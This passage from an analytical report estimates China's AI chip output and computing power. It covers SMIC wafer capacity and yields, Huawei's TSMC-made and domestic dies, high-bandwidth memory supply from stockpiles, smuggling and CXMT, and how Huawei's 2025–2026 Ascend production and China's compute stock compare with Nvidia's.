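Several analysts describe SMIC's capacity as a serious limit. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that it holds China back more immediately than the quality of its chip designs. The market research firm TrendForce warned in *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) that competition for N+2 wafers could sharply limit Cambricon's reported plan to more than triple its output in 2026. It later described advanced logic, high-bandwidth memory and packaging as all severely constrained in *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026).

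These warnings are mostly compatible with the calculation for Huawei. SMIC can have enough wafers for its largest AI customer but too few for the other fourteen. Liang and Li also compare manufacturing with design, not memory, so their argument is compatible with the view that memory is scarcer still. For a small designer that has secured its memory, wafers may well be what limits production.

SMIC and Huawei could also move wafers from phone chips to AI chips. Patel and colleagues point out that Oppo and Xiaomi, two other Chinese phone makers, can still have TSMC make their processors. If Huawei made fewer phone chips, Chinese buyers would still have phones, and SMIC could use the freed wafers for Ascend chips.

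### Disputed yields

The published yields for AI dies at SMIC are low, and their sourcing is weak. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* describes part of a Morgan Stanley report that someone posted on social media. The bank expected a yield of 30% by the end of 2025, with SMIC processing 7,000 wafers a month, mostly for Ascend. Tom's Hardware gives a yield of about 20% for Cambricon's dies.

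A process with a low yield on large dies can still make small ones quite well. Under the yield law, if 30% of Huawei's 665 mm² dies work, SMIC has 0.18 defects per square centimetre, fewer than the 0.26 in Epoch AI's example. On the same process, 48% of 400 mm² dies and 78% of phone processors would work.

A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so yields are hard to compare without knowing the die areas. Tom's Hardware contrasts Cambricon's 20% yield with the more than 60% that TSMC has achieved in test runs of its 2 nm process. If those test dies were small, the comparison overstates TSMC's advantage. A process that yields 60% on a 100 mm² die has almost three times as many defects per square centimetre as one that yields 30% on a 665 mm² die. Yield also depends on what counts as a working die. Cambricon's failures include dies that run but miss their speed or voltage targets,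 and the company could sell some of those as lower-grade products.

The wafer formula can also reveal inconsistent estimates. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis projection that Huawei would get more than 5 million 910B dies in the last quarter of 2026 if SMIC gave Ascend half its output, even at a yield below 50%. With 80 dies per wafer, that would take at least 83,000 wafers a month across SMIC's advanced lines. SemiAnalysis itself estimates a capacity of 60,000 wafers a month for 2026, which would require a yield of about 70%.

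### The dies from TSMC

SMIC's own contribution is hard to separate from the dies that TSMC made for Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made more than 2.9 million of these dies, and McGuire gives a similar estimate. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million and says Huawei bought them in 2024 through Sophgo, which acted as a shell company.

Those dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 chips in 2024, most of them single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the two years' chips contained just under 2 million dies. If 20% of dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million, fewer than it had from TSMC alone.

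SMIC was making Ascend dies during this time too, but estimates of how many range widely:

| Estimate for 2025 | Implied number of working Ascend dies from China |
|---|---|
| JP Morgan | about 0.65 million |
| Morgan Stanley | about 2.0 million |
| Patel and colleagues | about 2.5 million |

Morgan Stanley got its figure by multiplying a year's output of 7,000 wafers a month by 80 dies per wafer and a yield of 30%. The figure is probably too high, because the bank expected SMIC to reach that yield only at the end of the year. Patel and colleagues' figure comes from their forecast that SMIC would make the dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They did not expect Huawei to finish all those chips, because it did not have enough memory for them.

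Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out by about the middle of 2026. Epoch AI expects China to make 430,000 910Cs that year, which would take about 1.1 million more dies, allowing for packaging losses. That would bring the total since the start of 2024 to about 3.5 million dies, so at least 600,000 must come from SMIC. From 2027, Huawei will depend almost entirely on Chinese factories for its logic dies, unless it finds another way around the controls.

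### Chip counts for 2025

Three estimates of Huawei's chip output in 2025 are close. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips, Patel and colleagues that it shipped 805,000, and IDC that it shipped 812,000 in China. The agreement is reassuring, particularly because IDC counts sales instead of estimating output from factory data.

A much lower figure of 200,000 also circulated. Patel and colleagues reject it as far too low, and it must be wrong as a count of all the Ascends Huawei made. It is more plausible as an estimate of what Huawei could have made without TSMC's dies. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan expected Huawei to receive 600,000 to 650,000 dies from Chinese factories in 2025. Each 910C uses two dies, so after packaging losses these would have been enough for about 250,000 to 270,000 chips.

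JP Morgan counts "700 mm²-equivalent" dies, a unit that converts dies of different sizes into a standard area. Treating 650,000 of these as 650,000 chips would put Huawei's domestic output at about 2.4 times the number of chips those dies could make.

IDC counted 1.65 million cards from Chinese designers in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that the total for the Chinese market was about 4 million, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 160,000 from AMD. News coverage often confuses chips shipped in China with chips made by Chinese companies.

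Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, a ratio of about 5.6 to 1 between the two companies. Adding the 3 million TPUs that McGuire supposes Google made brings the American total to 7.5 million, about 4.5 times the Chinese designers' 1.65 million. Including AMD's and Amazon's chips would widen that gap.

### Chip counts for 2026

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to IDC figures reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. In 2025, Huawei sold about 500,000 of its 812,000 chips in the second half of the year. If 2026 follows the same pattern, Huawei will ship around 1.5 million chips, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for the year, whereas doubling the first-half figure gives only 1.14 million. At 1.5 million, Huawei would ship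 about a quarter as many chips as the 5.9 million expected from Nvidia, a noticeably smaller quantity gap than in 2025.

Shipments can differ from production when a company builds up unsold stock, but Huawei probably has little. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company could not make enough AI equipment for the Chinese market and so was limiting its expansion abroad. Huawei's shipments should therefore differ from its production mainly in timing, as when chips finished in December reach customers in January.

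The gap between production and use is wider for Nvidia's chips bound for China. Exame cites a Reuters report of 5 November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland in large numbers. These chips count towards Nvidia's production, and some sales data may already include them as shipments, but they add no computing power to mainland data centres until Beijing lets them in.

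Forecasts for all Chinese designers in 2026 are much further apart than those for Huawei:

| Source | What the figure covers | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES, April | "High-end" cloud chips from Chinese vendors | 2.1 million |
| IDC's 2025 count with TrendForce's growth rate | Chips from Chinese designers | 3.0 million |
| IDC's growth forecast for the market | All AI chips shipped in China, including foreign ones | 4.8 million |
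| TrendForce, according to Chinese media | "High-end" AI chips | 5 million |

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites other Chinese media for a TrendForce forecast of 5 million high-end chips, up 83% from 2025. That implies 2.7 million in 2025, far more than the 1.65 million cards IDC counted for all Chinese designers. Tom's Hardware reports the same growth rate without the total, and says the rate applies to chips developed by Chinese companies. Growth of 83% from IDC's 1.65 million would give about 3 million.

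The 83% and the 5 million may come from different forecasts. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia ve AMD'ye Çin'de şok* attributes the 83% to TrendForce but describes the 5 million as an earlier prediction for chips made in China. The 5 million is also close to IDC's forecast for the whole Chinese market, including Nvidia's chips. IDC expects that market to grow by 19% in 2026, from about 4 million chips to about 4.8 million.

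Sales in the first half of the year make 3 million more plausible than 5 million. Chinese brands accounted for about 64% of the 2 million AI chips shipped in China in that period, or about 1.3 million, according to World Journal's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. They would have to ship 1.7 million in the second half to reach 3 million, about a third more than in the first. They would have to ship 3.7 million to reach 5 million, nearly three times as many as in the first half.

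*China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (DIGITIMES, 2026) gives the lowest forecast, but it appeared before the half-year figures and covers only high-end chips, a category with no agreed threshold. The firm's growth rate implies that Chinese vendors shipped 900,000 such chips in 2025, a little over half of IDC's count. The forecast may therefore be accurate for the more powerful chips but leave out a large part of total output.

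China's share of the world market also depends on whether you count chips or their value. DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to have about 13% of the global market for high-end cloud chips in 2026. Global Times cites a Chinese think tank that measures the market in yuan and puts China's share of world AI chip supply at 6% for the first half of the year. If DIGITIMES is counting chips, price probably explains much of the difference, because most Chinese chips sell for far less than Nvidia's.

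### Mature-node output

China is one of the world's largest chipmakers by volume, and its total output is growing quickly. Most of its chips are mature-node chips, made on older processes (usually 28 nm and above) for products such as cars and household appliances. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, China now has about half of the world's capacity for mature and commodity chips, after expanding that capacity four times faster than global demand grew between 2014 and 2025.

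This capacity is of little use for AI chips, because a mature process makes transistors too large and power-hungry for a competitive logic die. To switch its lines to 7 nm, a factory would need DUV machines that can align many successive exposures within a few nanometres, and etching and deposition tools of matching precision. Chinese lithography machines are currently good enough for processes down to about 28 nm, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. China can therefore keep expanding its mature-node output with domestic lithography machines, but its 7 nm lines still depend on imported ones.

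SMIC's accounts show that AI chips are a small part of its output. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company processed the equivalent of 2.9 million 8-inch wafers in the second quarter of 2026, that its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity, and that most of the demand came from products other than AI chips. The industry conventionally reports totals in 8-inch (200 mm) wafers, but AI chips use 12-inch (300 mm) wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. SMIC's quarterly total therefore equals about 1.3 million 12-inch wafers, or 430,000 a month.

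SMIC's advanced lines, at 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, make up between a tenth and a seventh of its total wafer count. Huawei needs 4,400 wafers a month for its 2026 output of Ascend 950s, or about 1% of the total. SMIC could double its production of Ascend dies while barely changing that total, and it could add hundreds of thousands of wafers on mature processes without making one more AI chip.

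## Why memory limits the number of chips

SMIC could probably make enough logic dies for several times as many Ascend chips as Huawei will finish in 2026. The shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies can no longer legally import advanced HBM and have only begun to make their own.

A logic die is much less useful without fast memory. If the Ascend 950DT's memory were ten times slower, a program would have to perform 5,000 operations, instead of 500, on each byte it reads from memory to keep the chip busy, and few programs perform that many. In decode, the chip would spend most of its time waiting for data.

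### How HBM is made

Memory bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each. HBM is fast mainly because it has so many wires. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives the figures for HBM3E, the generation before the newest: 1,024 data connections per stack, each carrying up to 9.6 billion bits a second. Dividing by 8 to convert bits to bytes gives the bandwidth of one stack:

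1,024 × 9.6 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 1.23 terabytes a second

An ordinary circuit board has no room for such dense wiring, so the stack has to sit on the interposer, right beside the logic die. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that only two of the logic die's four edges are available for memory, because the chip's other connections need the rest. Memory makers therefore add capacity by making the stacks taller.

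Memory makers start with DRAM wafers much like those for ordinary memory. They etch narrow holes through the silicon and fill them with metal to form vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, which carry power and signals between the layers. Then they add tiny solder bumps, grind the wafers down to a few tens of microns, cut out the dies and stack 8 or 12 of them on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor.

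The vertical wires in HBM take up space that could have held memory. SK Hynix fits 0.296 gigabits into a square millimetre of one of its ordinary DRAM dies but only 0.16 into its HBM3. A wafer of HBM therefore holds little more than half as much data as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, even before losses to defects.

### How stacking lowers yield

One bad bond can ruin a whole stack. If every bond has the same chance of success, p, and a stack has n bonds, then:

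stacking yield = pⁿ

A stack of eight DRAM dies on a base die has eight bonds, and all of them must succeed for the stack to work. If 99% of bonds succeed, 92% of eight-die stacks and 89% of twelve-die stacks work. If only 95% succeed, the yields fall to 66% and 54%. In practice, tall stacks do worse than this calculation predicts because small flaws add up. A slight tilt that is harmless over a few layers can become too large over twelve.

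DRAM dies are also lost in testing and assembly. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) models eight-layer HBM3 from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, and assumes that 35% of the dies pass their tests and 70% of the stacks survive assembly. Only about a quarter of the dies on a wafer would then end up in a working stack. If failed bonds cause all the assembly losses, about 96% of CXMT's bonds succeed, and at that rate only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive assembly.

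ZDNet Korea's *중 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reports that CXMT has chosen SK Hynix's bonding method, which heats the finished stack to join all its layers and then fills the gaps with resin. Zakaria (2025) notes in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* that this method is faster than bonding each layer separately and removes heat better, but is worse at keeping thin dies flat. The resin also has to suit each factory's process, and SK Hynix spent years developing its own with a Japanese supplier.

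### The foreign stockpile

Until 2026 Huawei relied largely on foreign HBM. Samsung had trouble selling its HBM to Western AI chip designers, so it sold it to Chinese customers who passed it on to Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied China directly with 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

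Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, and Huawei would have used 7.6 million to make them at a packaging yield of 80%. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use all the remaining stacks in 2026.

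The remainder is a small difference between two large estimates, so it is sensitive to both. If Huawei received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, it had enough left for only 150,000 chips. If it received 90%, it had enough for 410,000.

### Smuggled memory

Estimates of smuggled HBM are much less reliable. Epoch AI takes the published revenues of two distributors of Samsung memory, counts everything above their usual level as smuggling, and converts that revenue into memory at $15 a gigabyte. It again assumes that Huawei got 80%. By this method, the HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough in the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, and the HBM smuggled in 2026 is enough for 80,000 950DTs. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and treats it as a scenario.

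The estimate depends heavily on the assumed price, because Chinese buyers reportedly pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial sources. At $45 a gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory, enough for about 27,000 chips instead of 80,000. However, the method leaves out memory that bypasses the two distributors, and Wang and colleagues believe some Chinese companies still obtain foreign HBM3.

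Whatever the true amount, Huawei doesn't seem to have enough HBM. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM.

### CXMT and XMC

CXMT took 9% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Nearly all of that revenue came from ordinary memory for products such as phones and computers. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect it to be using about 30,000 of 350,000 by the end of 2026.

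CXMT has had little commercial reason to move faster on HBM. A wafer of its ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide memory shortage lifted the company's operating margin to about 70% in early 2026. The prospectus for its Shanghai share sale doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to shift more capacity to HBM anyway, partly because the Chinese government wants it to.

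XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, produces HBM wafers for Huawei, and another Chinese company, SJSemi, packages them. In August 2025 their capacity was still at research scale. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT in 2026 and that Huawei gets all of it. Another chipmaker, JHICC, makes small amounts of the older HBM2E, mostly for testing and niche uses, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026).

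These figures allow a rough estimate of how many chips domestic HBM could support. Suppose CXMT's HBM output rises evenly from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026. With Epoch AI's five-month delay between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, only wafers started by the end of July count towards the year's production, or about 86,000. Epoch AI expects the year's 950DTs to have four stacks of 24 gigabytes, probably eight layers high. At the density of SK Hynix's HBM3, each DRAM die would measure about 150 mm², and a wafer would hold about 417 of them. With a total yield of 25%, CXMT's output would be:

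86,000 × 417 × 0.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.1 million stacks

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM. With XMC's output, Huawei would have about 950,000 stacks, enough for about 190,000 of its 950DT chips after packaging losses. Epoch AI's own estimate is 240,000, which is close for a calculation this rough.

### Huawei's 2026 output by memory source

Epoch AI adds up the four sources to get its estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026:

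| Chip | Memory | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 50% |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 29% |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 16% |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 5% |

Half of the chips have no HBM, a third use foreign HBM, and only about a sixth depend on Chinese HBM. Huawei's new flagship, the 950DT, needs larger and faster HBM stacks than those in the old stockpile, so Huawei has kept making the 910C.

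The four numbers are not equally reliable. The 750,000 figure comes from a news report about Huawei's plans, and the other three come from Epoch AI's model. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. IDC's count for the first half of the year is also consistent with the total, but it provides almost no evidence about domestic HBM. According to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*, Huawei first deployed the 950DT at scale in August, so the first-half shipments must have been almost entirely 950PRs and older chips.

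### Domestic HBM in November 2026

Epoch AI assumes in its estimate that CXMT was expanding HBM production quickly during 2026. But Downing (2026) reports in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November.

Earlier reports of Chinese HBM production have been premature. In August 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* repeated a claim that CXMT was already mass-producing HBM2, an older generation. In April 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that the company's HBM3 was still in testing and that CXMT was ordering only enough parts for samples. An industry source doubted that mass production would begin that year.

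CXMT has since moved on to HBM3E. In September The Information reported that it had started risk production, a limited run before a product is fully proven, and that Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon were testing the memory. A month later, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of the output was usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix (The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). One of them expected limited production to begin within two months, and one said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT plans to expand production in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*.

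This is too late to help Huawei's 2026 output. A memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so one started in October is not in a finished chip until March. To be finished in 2026, the 240,000 950DTs would need HBM that CXMT and XMC started making by July, when CXMT was apparently still struggling with HBM3.

Huawei had enough memory to start deploying 950DTs in August. It calls this memory HiZQ 2.0 and describes it as its own HBM, but hasn't disclosed where or how it is made, according to Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio*. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use a custom design instead of the industry standard, so CXMT could be supplying Huawei even though CXMT's standard HBM3 is late. The memory could also come from XMC or from abroad.

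Delivery times suggest that supply is tight. In early December 聯合新聞網 reported that Huawei was still testing its large 950DT systems and expected to supply them in volume around the end of the year or early in 2027. Some customers who had ordered Ascends in the previous two months would have to wait until the second half of 2027. DeepSeek alone plans to install 160,000 950DTs, half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole year.

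Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with domestic HBM therefore looks more likely to be too high than too low. If CXMT's expansion started three months later than in the calculation above, about 52,000 wafers would count towards 2026 instead of 86,000. Reducing Epoch AI's estimate in proportion gives about 145,000 of these chips and a total of 1.4 million Ascends. With no domestic HBM, the total would be 1.26 million.

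Even a complete failure of domestic HBM would reduce Huawei's chip count by only 16%. It would reduce the chips' combined memory bandwidth by about 25%, because the 950DT has the fastest memory in the range. Huawei could replace some of the missing 950DTs with 950PRs, which use the same logic dies, if it could get enough of the slower memory they need. The chip count would then hardly change, but a larger share of the chips would have slower memory.

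### The slower memory in the 950PR

Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as its own HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, which CXMT was already making in large quantities when 950PR production began. A purported photograph of the chip supports this, showing what look like memory modules too far from the two central compute dies to be HBM. Epoch AI also thinks CXMT may have designed a special type of memory for Huawei, somewhere between LPDDR and HBM.

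The 950PR's cheaper memory holds 128 gigabytes, as much as the 910C's, but has half the 910C's bandwidth and 40% of the 950DT's. The 950PR needs 80 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, while the 950DT can read the same amount in 32 milliseconds.

The 950DT reaches its peak speed at 500 operations per byte, while the 950PR needs 1,250 to reach the same speed. A program that performs 500 operations per byte can therefore run at full speed on the 950DT but at only 40% of that speed on the 950PR. Above 1,250 operations per byte, the two chips are equally fast.

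This is why Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for prefill. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth and also lacks HBM. But Nvidia sells it as a cheaper product alongside a large supply of chips with HBM, while the 950PR makes up half of Huawei's output for the year.

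## Multiplying the two into total computing power

Epoch AI's figures for 2026 give both the number of chips each company makes and their combined peak speed in H100-equivalents (H100e). Dividing the second by the first gives the average chip:

| | Chips | Computing power (H100e) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 0.59 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 23 million | 3.9 |
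| Gap | 3.9 times | 26 times | 6.6 times |

Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is 6.6 times as fast, so it produces about 26 times as much computing power. Huawei's total is 3.8% of Nvidia's. At the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals that most favor Huawei, that share would be 6%, and Nvidia would still produce about 17 times as much.

The 6.6-fold gap is between averages over all the chips the two companies make, so it depends on their product mix as well as on their best chips. Each Ascend 950 counts as 0.51 H100e and each older 910C as 0.76, so the 910Cs make up 29% of Huawei's chips but more than a third of its computing power. Nvidia's B300 counts as only about 2.5 H100e in 8-bit arithmetic, but the newer Rubin chips raise Nvidia's average to 3.9. It is therefore partly a coincidence that the average gap is so close to the 6.75-fold gap between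 the B300 and the 950 in 4-bit arithmetic.

Chip count alone overstates Huawei's computing power 6.6 times, and average chip speed alone overstates it nearly four times. Chip count also overstates Huawei's growth. The count rises by 88% in 2026, from 800,000 to 1.5 million, but computing power rises by only about 66%, from 530,000 to 880,000 H100e, because most of the new chips are 950s.

The figure of 26 covers two companies. If Google and the smaller Chinese designers keep their 2025 proportions, the gap between American and Chinese designers is about 28 times.

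### What H100-equivalents leave out

An H100-equivalent is a unit of peak arithmetic speed. It does not account for software, networking or memory, and its value depends on the number format used for the comparison.

The format matters most for the 910C, which has no native support for FP8. On Epoch AI's 16-bit comparison, the 430,000 910Cs expected in 2026 count as about 327,000 H100e. If they had to run an FP8 model in 16-bit arithmetic, they would count as half that, because the H100 runs FP8 at twice its 16-bit speed. Huawei's total would then fall to about 720,000 H100e, and the gap would widen to 32 times.

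Software has a similar effect. In DeepSeek's test, the 910C's performance relative to the H100 was about a fifth lower than its datasheet implies. If all of Huawei's 2026 chips fell short by that much, their combined computing power would be about 700,000 H100e, and the gap would be 33 times. The 950 works differently from the 910C, so its shortfall could be larger or smaller.

Networking is harder to quantify. Ten thousand chips scattered over a hundred server rooms have the same H100e total as ten thousand in one cluster, but only the cluster can train a large model.

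Totals based on arithmetic power alone can understate China's computing power because they ignore memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but very fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts China's purchases at about 1.5 million H20s, equal to only 224,000 H100e by arithmetic power. But it describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at serving a finished model to users. For that work, the same chips could be worth more than 1.5 million H100s, nearly seven times the H100e figure.

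### The gap in memory bandwidth

One can repeat the multiplication with memory bandwidth in place of arithmetic. For Huawei's expected output in 2026, the two measures compare as follows:

| Chip | Number | Total H100e | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Total bandwidth (million TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | 1.6 | 1.20 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 327,000 | 3.2 | 1.38 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 162,000 | 4.0 | 1.28 |
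| All | 1.5 million | 868,000 | 2.6 | 3.86 |

(The H100e column adds up to slightly less than Epoch AI's 880,000, which comes from a fuller model.)

Nvidia's total bandwidth has to be worked out from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia ships 71 times as much as Huawei. For Huawei, the estimate counts only the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which have a combined 0.96 million terabytes a second. Nvidia's chips must therefore have about 68 million in total, or 11.6 each, which is 4.5 times Huawei's average. Multiplying that by the quantity gap of 3.9 gives a total gap of about 18 times.

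For work limited by memory bandwidth, such as decode, Huawei therefore trails by a factor of 18 rather than 26. The ranking of its products also changes, because the 950PR contributes the most computing power but the least memory bandwidth.

Epoch AI's own headline figures for domestic memory show Huawei much further behind, but they do not cover its whole output. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would be nearly 200 times behind Nvidia in arithmetic in 2026 and have 1.4% of its bandwidth. This baseline also leaves out the 950PR, whose slower memory probably comes from China too. With the 950PR included, Chinese memory would support about 990,000 chips, or 500,000 H100e, and the arithmetic gap would be about 46 times. That seems the fairer measure of what Huawei could make in 2026 without foreign memory.

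### China's installed stock

ChinaTalk tried to count all the chips that Chinese companies can use, and arrived at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It compares this with about 20 million H100e sold by the world's leading chip designers. Its components can be added up one at a time:

| Source of the chips | H100e | Running total | Running total as a share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
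| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 463,000 | 0.46 million | 2% |
| Huawei | 701,000 | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Other Chinese designers | 204,000 | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 2.85 million | 14% |

The second row nearly matches Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% for the share that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, which covers only the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought. The 5% is roughly what Chinese companies own on the books, while the 14% is what they can use.

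The estimate for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies whose accounts show their sales to China. ChinaTalk's 90% range for these imports is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. The range for Chinese designers is wider, at 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, mostly because their chips' real speeds are uncertain. The smaller designers sold about 1.2 million chips by this count, almost as many as Huawei's 1.25 million, but contributed less than a quarter of the domestic computing power.

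Smuggling is much harder to estimate. ChinaTalk takes a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and adds 312,000 H100e for 2025 from its own simulation. The 2025 median is fragile, since it was 240,000 until a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China became public. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000 H100e up to the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. With Epoch AI's median, the stock inside China would be about 2 million H100e instead of 1.8 million.

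The gap in the computing power each country owns is narrower than the gap in production. China's stock includes a great deal of Nvidia hardware, which counts as American production. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, or about 14 million H100e. That is 12 times what Chinese companies own counting only legal imports and Huawei's chips, and just under 8 times counting smuggled chips and those of smaller Chinese designers as well.

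### The demand-side check

A companion ChinaTalk article estimates the demand for computing power from China's AI services. It adds up the needs of chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance, and gets 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Data centres need spare capacity for busy hours, so the article assumes that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, which raises the requirement to 431,000. It then adds 128,000 for training, based on an estimate that Chinese developers use 298 million H100e-hours a year on clusters that run for four months of the year at 80% utilization.

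The total is about 558,000 H100e, far below the supply-side count. The article estimates that 20% of China's chips are in operation at a given moment, since many are in transit, waiting for installation or idle between training runs. Dividing the total by 20% gives 2.8 million H100e for all of China's chips. This is almost exactly the supply-side figure, although the two authors did not compare results until they had finished.

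The match is less reassuring than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the 20% used in the last step. Using 30% gives 1.9 million, and 10% gives 5.6 million. The calculation also seems to count idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips standing idle between requests or training runs. If a fifth of the fleet is working at any moment, the 20% should be applied only to the computing power in use, which is 237,000 H100e for inference and, averaged over the year, 34,000 for training. Dividing that total by 20% gives only about 1.4 million. The supply-side count is safer to rely on, with the demand-side article taken as evidence that China's stock is in the low millions.

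### The official Chinese figure

An official Chinese total sounds far larger. According to a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's estimate, a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025. A PFLOPS is a thousand TFLOPS, and the unit is used for arithmetic on numbers of any length. An H100 performs 0.989 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, so the official total equals 1.6 million H100e if it is for 16-bit numbers, or 0.8 million if it is for 8-bit numbers.

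The 16-bit reading is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. It would give China about 8% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide, more than Epoch AI's 5% but well below ChinaTalk's 14%. Such a national total presumably covers data centres in China, whoever made their chips, and excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Imports in 2026

The largest possible addition to China's stock in 2026 was Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and so counts as one H100e. After the United States decided to allow sales, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what Nvidia ships to American customers for use in the United States, a third party must test the chips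 in the United States, and chips that enter the country for testing incur a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers.

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Ten buyers with licences of that size could take a million H200s, which would have more computing power than all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

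Beijing has kept imports far below that because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by November. The 600,000 still in Hong Kong have about two thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year. If Beijing let them in, China's usable computing power would jump without any change in what its factories can make.

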